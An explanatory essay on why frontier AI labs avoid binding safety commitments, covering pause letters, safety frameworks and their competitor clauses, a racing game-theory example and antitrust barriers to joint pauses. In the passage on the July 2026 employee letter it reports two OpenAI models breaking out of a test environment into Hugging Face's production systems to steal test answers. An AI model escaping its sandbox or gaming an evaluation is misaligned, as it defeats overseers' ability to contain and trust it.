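# Why AI Labs Decline Binding Safety Commitments: Competition, Antitrust, Liability and Immature Science

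## What labs were asked to promise and what makes a promise binding

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners, legislators and some of the labs' own employees have asked these companies to agree in advance to limits on their work. Some wanted a halt to training, some wanted a fixed level of danger that no lab would cross, and some wanted an outside examiner who could keep an unsafe model off the market. The labs have agreed to much of this in general terms, but they have seldom accepted a binding commitment, which is a promise that someone other than the lab can enforce or that the lab cannot drop at will. Most of their promises are voluntary commitments, which are public statements that the company may change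 and that no outsider is responsible for enforcing.

### Pauses, thresholds and outside checks

The best-known request for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The signatories called on all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Because the request was for all labs to stop together,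 a lab's reply that it cannot stop alone raises a fair point about competition but does not fully address the letter.

No lab paused and no government imposed a moratorium. A year later, Musk's own AI company, xAI, was signing international commitments as a frontier developer. The idea returned in 2026 in a milder form called pacing, which means slowing development without stopping it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed a letter that July calling for the ability to pace frontier development, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter followed a security breach, described by Fortune (2026), in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Outside campaigners still ask for more. *AISN #83*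 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down.

The second kind of request was for labs to set capability thresholds. These are stated levels of dangerous ability, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, at which a lab must add safeguards or stop. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to set such thresholds for themselves. According to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it applies. The framework had to name the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". "In the extreme", a company would not develop or deploy a model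 at all if it could not keep the risks below these thresholds.

On its face, that is a stronger promise than the one the 2023 signatories wanted, because it has no six-month limit and is unilateral, so it holds whatever other labs do. But the rest of the text weakens it considerably. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the science is still developing, a company's approach "may evolve in the future", so long as it explains the change publicly. Bengio welcomed the agreement in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), but added that it "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

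The largest American developers had published their frameworks by February 2025, though xAI's was still a draft. The developers have since revised them, and Anthropic has rewritten its own, so the Seoul text matters today mostly as the origin of this type of document.

Requests for outside checks differ in how much power they would give the outsider. More than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about embedded evaluators, who are outside examiners with ongoing, employee-like access to a lab. They asked that these evaluators have no significant business ties to the companies and see what senior staff doing the same work would see. Evaluators would also be able to speak to the board directly and publish their findings with only limited redaction, but the signatories did not ask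 for them to have a right to halt a release.

Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, licensed verification organisations would assess the largest developers' safeguards and prescribe corrections. The Secretary of Commerce, not these organisations, could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An ordinary bad evaluation result would probably not be enough to justify a suspension.

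### From reputation to statute

How firmly a promise binds depends on who can act on a breach and, separately, on who can change the terms.

Outsiders have the least power to enforce a promise when it is backed only by reputation. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the audit reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text left room for turning the steps into law later. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted it as a decision to stick with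 self-regulation. A signatory that ignored the accord would risk bad press and the president's anger. That would matter to a company that wants federal goodwill, but no one can be sure it would happen.

Britain's experience with model testing suggests how such promises fare. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly (2024). In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. Press reports are not the strongest evidence of dealings between a company and a government, but the institute had only a voluntary arrangement to rely on.

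A contract gives a named party terms it can enforce. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models from the inside. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo disclosed. OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI broke those terms, Apollo could presumably go to court, but a member of the public could not. The arrangement is also temporary, giving Apollo's team of six four months. The contract restricts Apollo too, which may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

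A corporate charter has more direct control over how a company makes decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, and it is loose enough to allow almost any decision about a particular model. A charter could include a much stricter rule, such as requiring an independent trustee's consent before any model is released. Changing that rule would take a formal amendment, which is much harder than revising a policy on the company's website.

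Statutes impose requirements that companies can't opt out of. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that an Illinois law Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries. Legislators can't easily keep technical details up to date, so they often leave them to a regulator. For example, the FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year.

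Some labs have also discussed an option between voluntary pledges and government regulation. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks among Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. How firmly such a body would bind labs depends on whether they could leave it and keep releasing models.

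The usual safety framework sits near the bottom of this scale, a little above reputation alone. The lab writes it, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, and can replace the text at any time. Unlike a speech, it is specific enough for outsiders to notice a breach or a deletion. A few laws now attach duties to these frameworks, but where no such law applies, they are voluntary commitments.

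### Four answers short of yes

Suppose an outside group asks a lab to adopt the following sentence: "We will not release a model above the threshold until an independent evaluator has confirmed that our safeguards are adequate." A lab that does not want to accept can refuse, weaken the wording, make the promise depend on rivals, or say that government should decide. In policy text (all four sentences are invented) the answers might look like this:

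- Refusal: "Our leadership decides when to release a model, and we do not submit that decision to outside approval."
- Weaker wording: "Before releasing a model that may exceed the threshold, we will aim to consult independent evaluators where appropriate."
- Dependence on rivals: "We will wait for an evaluator's confirmation once every developer of comparable models verifiably does the same."
- Deferral to government: "Whether such a model may be released is a question for government, and we will follow any law that settles it."

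A lab's outright refusal is easier to recognize than a weakened promise, which still mentions thresholds and evaluators. In the weaker version, "consult" has replaced "confirmed", and "aim to" and "where appropriate" leave nothing that the lab could clearly violate.

A promise can also weaken without anyone changing its text. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access. The pilot that followed in November appeared "much more restrictive", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presented it as fulfilling the White House accord, a later and looser promise. The company also called the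 pilot a first phase, so fuller access may yet come.

A commitment can depend on rivals in two ways. A conditional commitment takes effect only if named rivals verifiably do the same, so its force depends on who counts as a rival and what counts as verification. The invented sentence covers "every developer", so a single holdout would free all the others. Under a competitor clause, the safeguards apply from the first day, but the lab may change them in response to what rivals do.

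Deferral to government is the hardest of the four to judge from the words alone. The 2023 signatories themselves wanted a government moratorium if the labs could not agree on a pause, so a lab that defers to government may be agreeing with them, or it may be counting on government to do nothing. Observers can find out by watching what the lab does when a legislature takes up a bill.

### Stated and inferred reasons

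A stated reason is one that a lab has given publicly. It needs different evidence from an inferred reason, which observers attribute to the lab based on its conduct or situation.

A document, testimony or an executive's on-the-record statement is enough to establish what reason a lab gave. When the Seoul commitments came out, for example, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said in the UK government announcement that the company was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches alongside the science. Her statement establishes that OpenAI publicly favoured flexible commitments and cited the state of the science as its reason, but not that the science determined the company's position. To show that, one would want internal records from before the decision, or a case in which the obstacle went away and the lab then signed.

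Inferred reasons rest on conduct, lobbying, timing and financial interest, but the same conduct usually fits more than one motive. In October 2026 Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. A sceptic will infer that they also feared embarrassment. The terms that Apollo later disclosed do not settle the question. They bar redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable, as one would expect if trade secrets were the real worry. They also restrict the use of employees' remarks, which covers more than trade secrets but could equally be a precaution against publishing hearsay.

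Four reasons for declining binding commitments recur, some given by labs and others by observers. The competition argument is that a lab which holds back alone loses ground to its rivals, and someone else builds the dangerous model anyway. The antitrust argument is that rivals who agree to slow down together may be breaking laws that forbid competitors to restrict output. The liability argument is that a precise public promise gives plaintiffs and prosecutors a text to use against the company that made it. The measurement argument is that nobody can yet test models well enough to say where a fixed limit should lie or whether a model has crossed it.

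## The competition argument: a lab that holds back alone loses ground

The simplest competition argument is that a lab loses customers when it delays a model, and with them the revenue that pays for chips and researchers, so it may never catch up. Anthropic gave a version based on safety as its reason for withdrawing a public promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

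Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a careful lab can also lead its rivals to act more responsibly, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He said that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company. He considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

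He concedes that a leading lab speeds up the whole field and, in a footnote, that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not ahead. Both points weaken the case for staying in front. If a lab in second or third place keeps much of its influence, it loses less by holding back than version 3.0 implies. The argument also holds only if the careful lab's models are much safer than those of whoever would replace it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

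### Anthropic's pause promise, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. It sorted these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In the 2023 text, Anthropic said it could envisage loosening these restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments.

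By May 2025, in version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the pause had become quite specific. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, which guard against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers, and Anthropic could not supply them at once, it could first use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic would also compare any new model in training with this model. If the new one was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had met the security standard.

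Under a footnote in the same version, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own required safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would add little to a danger that already existed. If it did so, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

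Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause promise. It separated what Anthropic expected to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, of which Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as quoted by Futurism. Kaplan also doubted that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes TIME's report. Anthropic also complained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, which is part of the measurement argument.

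Anthropic did not need this change to deal with the case it said it was worried about. The footnote in version 2.2 already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a reckless rival pulled ahead, and in version 3.0 Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

The rewrite changed the default. Under version 2.2, the safeguards held unless Anthropic could point to a dangerous rival, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it can point to favourable circumstances. This matters a great deal because Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The footnote did not, however, apply to rivals who were only somewhat less careful and were taking Anthropic's customers, which may have been the more realistic worry.

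### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic's current promises about rivals are in Appendix A of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The appendix has three scenarios, and the first two apply only to models Anthropic calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or looks set to, and automated research is a plausible cause.

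In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is on the way to one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

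In the third scenario, a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix omits the case in which rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, so Anthropic has no duty to delay then. The competition argument is about this case, which is probably the usual one when several labs release comparable models within months of each other. The second scenario does not apply if even one competitor is careless, and Anthropic itself judges whether the evidence about competitors is strong.

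In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic (2026) presented this as a clarification rather than a significant change of substance, since it had always been free to pause when it thought that appropriate. That is right, but every company has that freedom. Outsiders can learn something about Anthropic's attitude from the statement, but they cannot use it to hold the company to anything.

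Another part of the policy contains a better safeguard. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' systems pose the danger anyway. If it does so while judging the industry-wide risk to be high, it must explain in a published risk report, subject to redactions, how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, must both explicitly approve the report.

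### How the competitor clauses differ

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made their safeguards depend on what rivals do. Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases or develops a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

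In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole. The company said these safeguards would do society little good unless all relevant developers adopted them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

| Policy | Trigger | Conditions on using it | Duty to disclose |
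|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A rival passes or nears a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic's added risk would be small | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Duties to delay start only if Anthropic leads or all close rivals are careful | Clear or strong evidence, as judged by Anthropic | Since version 3.0, explain any reliance on rivals' risks in a risk report |
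| OpenAI (April 2025) | A rival develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, no meaningful increase in overall risk, and safeguards still above the rival's | Announce the adjustment and support the comparison with information |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols | None stated | None specific to the clause |

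OpenAI's clause has the strictest evidence requirement of the four, because OpenAI can use it only after a rival has cut corners, not on a rumour that one is about to. Its weakness is that OpenAI only has to remain more careful than that rival, so the more careless the rival is, the further OpenAI can lower its own standards. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether that condition is met. Google DeepMind could invoke its clause almost any day, since some relevant developer will nearly always lack similar protocols.

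### Two labs, worked through

An example with illustrative numbers shows when the competition argument works. Two labs share a market worth 100. If both race or both hold back, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. The chance of a disaster is 20% if both race, 18% if only one does, and 5% if neither does. A disaster costs each lab 100, whoever caused it.

Each lab's expected result is its market share minus the chance of disaster times the loss from one. A lab that races while its rival holds back can expect 90 − 0.18 × 100 = 72. The table gives the other results and those for a loss of 400.

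| What the rival does | Hold back (loss 100) | Race (loss 100) | Hold back (loss 400) | Race (loss 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 45 | 72 | 30 | 18 |
| Races | −8 | 30 | −62 | −30 |

With a loss of 100, a lab does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, the lab gets 72 by racing and 45 by holding back. If the rival races, it gets 30 by racing and −8 by holding back. So both labs race and end up with 30 each, instead of the 45 each they would have had if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not solve it, because a lab that was certain of its rival's restraint would still gain 27 by racing. The labs need an agreement that somebody enforces, and both have a reason to want one.

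With a loss of 400, racing is still the better reply to a rival that races (−30 against −62), but holding back is now the better reply to a rival that holds back (30 against 18). No penalty is needed to stop a lab from racing against a rival that holds back, because the lab would lose by doing so. Each lab only needs enough assurance that the other will hold back. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 30p − 62(1 − p) and racing is worth 18p − 30(1 − p), so holding back is better once p is above about 73%.

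The dilemma becomes an assurance problem when the loss from a disaster reaches about 308. If its rival is certain to race, a lab does better by holding back only when that loss exceeds 2,000. This second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts the chance of disaster only from 20% to 18%, while the lab loses 40 points of market share.

In version 3.0 Anthropic went further, and argued that one lab pausing alone could make the world less safe. If the 18% in the example is raised to 22% to reflect this, no loss, however large, justifies holding back against a rival that races. But the case for holding back together gets stronger, because a lab that races while its rival holds back now raises the chance of disaster from 5% to 22%. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back once the loss exceeds about 235.

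Even at full strength, the competition argument counts only against unilateral promises. A lab can consistently refuse to stop alone and still offer to sign a binding agreement to stop if its rivals sign too. If it refuses that agreement as well, it needs another reason. It might doubt that anyone could verify its rivals' conduct, or think the danger too small to justify slowing down.

The 90/10 split in the example is especially doubtful. Suppose a lab that held back alone kept 45 and the racer got only 55. Then holding back would be the better response to a rival that also holds back, even with a loss of 100. With a loss of 400, it would be the better choice whatever the rival does. Investors may not expect a short delay to produce anything like a 90/10 split. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would hold back its next frontier model for six weeks (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces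 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose after the announcement.

### What the theory of racing adds

In the example each lab has only two choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, lets each team choose any safety level between 0 and 1. That level is the chance that the team's AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing.

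In a race between two teams that know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster. If the other team stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. If it overtakes by cutting its own safety to just under s − d, its expected payoff is about s − d. It will stay behind as long as s is no more than d/e, so the leader can keep its lead with a safety level of up to d/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 with the same lead, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

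This result fits the first scenario in Anthropic's appendix well. A lab with a clear lead can use it to be more cautious, and Anthropic promises to do so until the lead is gone. But in the model, adding teams can increase the danger. More information can too, because teams choose less safety when they know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

That complicates conditional commitments, which depend on labs being able to check on each other. But a lab only needs to know whether its rival is keeping to agreed safeguards, not how capable the rival's next model is. An inspector who reported only on the safeguards could confirm this without revealing how close the race was. In practice, information about safeguards is hard to separate from information about capability. Safeguards apply once a model reaches a certain level of ability, so confirming that they are in place reveals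 that the model has reached that level.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), asked what would make companies more willing to cooperate. They identified five factors, each of which corresponds to something in the two-lab example:

- High trust: each lab thinks it likely that the other will hold back. This is the probability p.
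- Shared upside: both gain more from holding back together (the 30).
- Low exposure: a lab loses less if it holds back and the other races (the −62).
- Low advantage: a lab gains less by racing against a careful rival (the 18).
- Shared downside: both do worse if both race (the −30).

The list suggests remedies other than trust. If governments or large customers favoured careful labs, so that a lab that held back alone ended up at −40 instead of −62, the confidence it would need in its rival would drop from about 73% to about 45%. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommended that companies work together on shared research problems and open more of their development to outside oversight. They were wary of talk about an AI race because a company that expects its rivals to defect has less reason to cooperate.

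### The employees' statement of July 2026

Many people inside the labs seem to see the problem the same way. In their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, they asked for the ability to pace development. Any lab can already slow down on its own, so the signatories presumably meant a way to get the labs to slow down together and to know that they have done so.

The signatures are decent evidence that staff would accept a coordinated slowdown, although they do not show how many would accept one if their own employer lost its lead. OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements are weaker evidence that the companies would accept one, because endorsing the ability to slow down did not commit them to using it or require them to change a release date.

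Amodei's essays of autumn 2026 take the idea further. He proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. In November Amodei outlined legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the outline voluntarily. This roughly fits the competition argument, since Anthropic acts alone on evaluators, who put it at little disadvantage against its rivals, but looks to governments and other companies to govern the overall pace of the field.

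### Was the old promise worth anything?

A promise to pause is useful only if the lab keeps it when pausing would hurt the lab. Anthropic dropped its promise before the situation it feared had arisen, by its own account. On this view, the promise was never worth much. Rivals could not rely on it because the board could rewrite it, and anyone who joined Anthropic or trusted it because of the promise was mistaken about what they were getting.

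The timing strengthens the objection. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed one of the thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold required the ASL-3 security standard and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals, but it would not have forced a pause by itself. The next threshold in that series required, at a minimum, security against theft by states, which is far harder to achieve. It is reasonable to infer that Anthropic could see an expensive obligation coming, though the timing alone does not prove that it acted for this reason.

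Anthropic replies that the policy was always a living document, and that it is more honest to publish goals the company expects to meet than a guarantee it may have to break. In version 3.0, Anthropic also said the earlier policy had succeeded in forcing teams to get difficult safety work done, and it intends its new published goals to do the same. GovAI credits safety frameworks of this kind with serving as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

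*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei answered critics in October 2026 by saying that Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, for four months and had turned away firms under Chinese state control. Amodei has also written that the company gave up revenue and large parts of its commercial lead at many points, and that it "would stop" if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, called Anthropic "a frustrating company" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* but credited it with bold stands, some of which required substantial sacrifices.

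These replies are a good answer to the charge that the promise was empty, because a rule can change how a company behaves for two and a half years even if the company would not have kept it in the worst case. The replies do less to justify the promise that replaced it. Anthropic's past sacrifices are evidence of its character, and an outsider may reasonably give them weight, but Anthropic was free not to make them. The competition argument was a reason for Anthropic to stop promising to pause alone, but not a reason to leave the conditions of the new promise to its own judgement, when an outside body could have decided whether its rivals were being careful enough. A rival that has watched Anthropic withdraw one promise also has more reason to want the next one in a form that Anthropic cannot withdraw.

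## The antitrust argument: a joint slowdown may be illegal

If no lab will stop alone, the labs could stop together, but American law may forbid them to agree to do so. An agreement among rivals to hold back their products is one of the oldest offences in competition law, because it usually leaves customers with fewer and worse products at higher prices. A lab can therefore sincerely say that it wants a joint slowdown but that its lawyers will not let it sign an agreement.

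### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement that unreasonably restrains trade.

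Companies can have an agreement without putting anything in writing, as long as they share a commitment to a common plan. A court can infer that commitment from meetings, assurances or conduct that would make no sense for any of them alone. Section 1 does not cover decisions that a company makes by itself. If one lab stops training and its rivals then stop for reasons of their own, none of them violates Section 1. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint describing parallel conduct must fail unless it also contains facts that suggest an actual agreement.

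Whether the restraint is unreasonable depends on which of two tests the court applies. Some agreements are per se illegal, which means that a court condemns them without examining their purpose or benefits. Price-fixing is the standard example. Courts treat limits on output the same way, since companies can push up prices by agreeing to sell less as surely as by agreeing on the price. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts do this because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". Courts accept that the rule will occasionally condemn a harmless agreement because it saves them from a long inquiry in every case.

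Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff has to show substantial harm to competition, usually by defining a market and showing that the defendants have power in it. The defendants can then point to a benefit, such as a better product, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the case, because defendants win most rule of reason cases but have almost nothing left to argue in a per se case once the plaintiff has proved the agreement.

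Courts do not always apply the per se rule to limits on output. In the NCAA case, the Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, but the NCAA still lost. AI labs can't easily make that argument, since each can build and sell a model without the others. They would have a better chance if they presented a pause as a minor but necessary part of a wider joint project, such as shared safety testing.

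### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) concerned a trade association whose code of ethics forbade members to bid against each other on price. The association said that price competition would lower the quality of engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. A defendant may therefore argue that its rule improves competition, but not that competition is too dangerous for its industry.

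Labs defending a pause would make nearly the same argument as the engineers, that competition makes them cut corners and that people may die as a result. Their evidence might well be better, but that may not be enough, because the Court objected to the kind of argument the engineers made. An unnamed contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a business lobby's poll of antitrust experts, thought the decision arguably stops agencies from offsetting harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. The contributor also feared that if safety could excuse a restraint, a long list of other social goals would come to be accepted as excuses too.

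The labs could try to get around the case by arguing that safety is part of the product. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so a common standard might help them find the safer models they want. Courts are used to private bodies setting safety standards, and usually judge those standards under the rule of reason. The argument might work for a shared rule about testing before release, but it is harder to make for an agreement to release nothing, which leaves customers without any new product.

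Felstead also suggests arguing that frontier AI is different in kind because its worst risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. A court might then be more willing to allow a monitored pause that starts when a model fails a test. This is probably the best moral argument for a pause, but it may not help much legally, because a benefit to bystanders is not a benefit to competition, and *Professional Engineers* seems to allow courts to consider only benefits to competition.

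A lab's lawyers may advise against signing even if they don't expect to lose in court. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that they also have to consider years of litigation, follow-on class actions and state attorneys general who are not bound by any federal decision to leave the labs alone. Successful private plaintiffs collect three times their loss. Suppose, for illustration, that ten million subscribers each pay $240 a year and a jury finds that a joint pause made a year's subscription worth 5% less. The loss is $12 each, or $120 million in total, which the court triples to $360 million. The plaintiffs may collect all of it from any one defendant. Felstead concludes that the risk of scrutiny may deter labs even from demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

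### Coordinated pausing, version by version

In 2023 the AI governance researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers, once notified, pause work on similar models. The developers investigate the dangerous capability, find ways to mitigate it, and resume work once they meet defined safety thresholds. The scheme has several versions, and the antitrust risk of each depends on how firmly it commits the labs.

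Suppose Lab A's new model turns out to give real help with building a biological weapon, and Lab B is two weeks from releasing a similar model.

Under voluntary pausing, Lab A announces the failure and Lab B decides for itself whether to pause, subject to any public pressure. Felstead thinks this raises little antitrust concern because there is no agreement. But the competition argument applies again, since Lab B is free to release its model and take Lab A's customers. Lab B would also be wise not to call Lab A before deciding, because a plaintiff could cite the call as the fact beyond parallel conduct that *Twombly* requires to allege an agreement.

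Under a formal agreement, Lab B has to stop because it promised Lab A it would, and its customers lose a product that might have been safe. This version of a slowdown is the most likely to be per se illegal, because competitors have agreed to restrict supply and are not making anything together that might justify the restriction.

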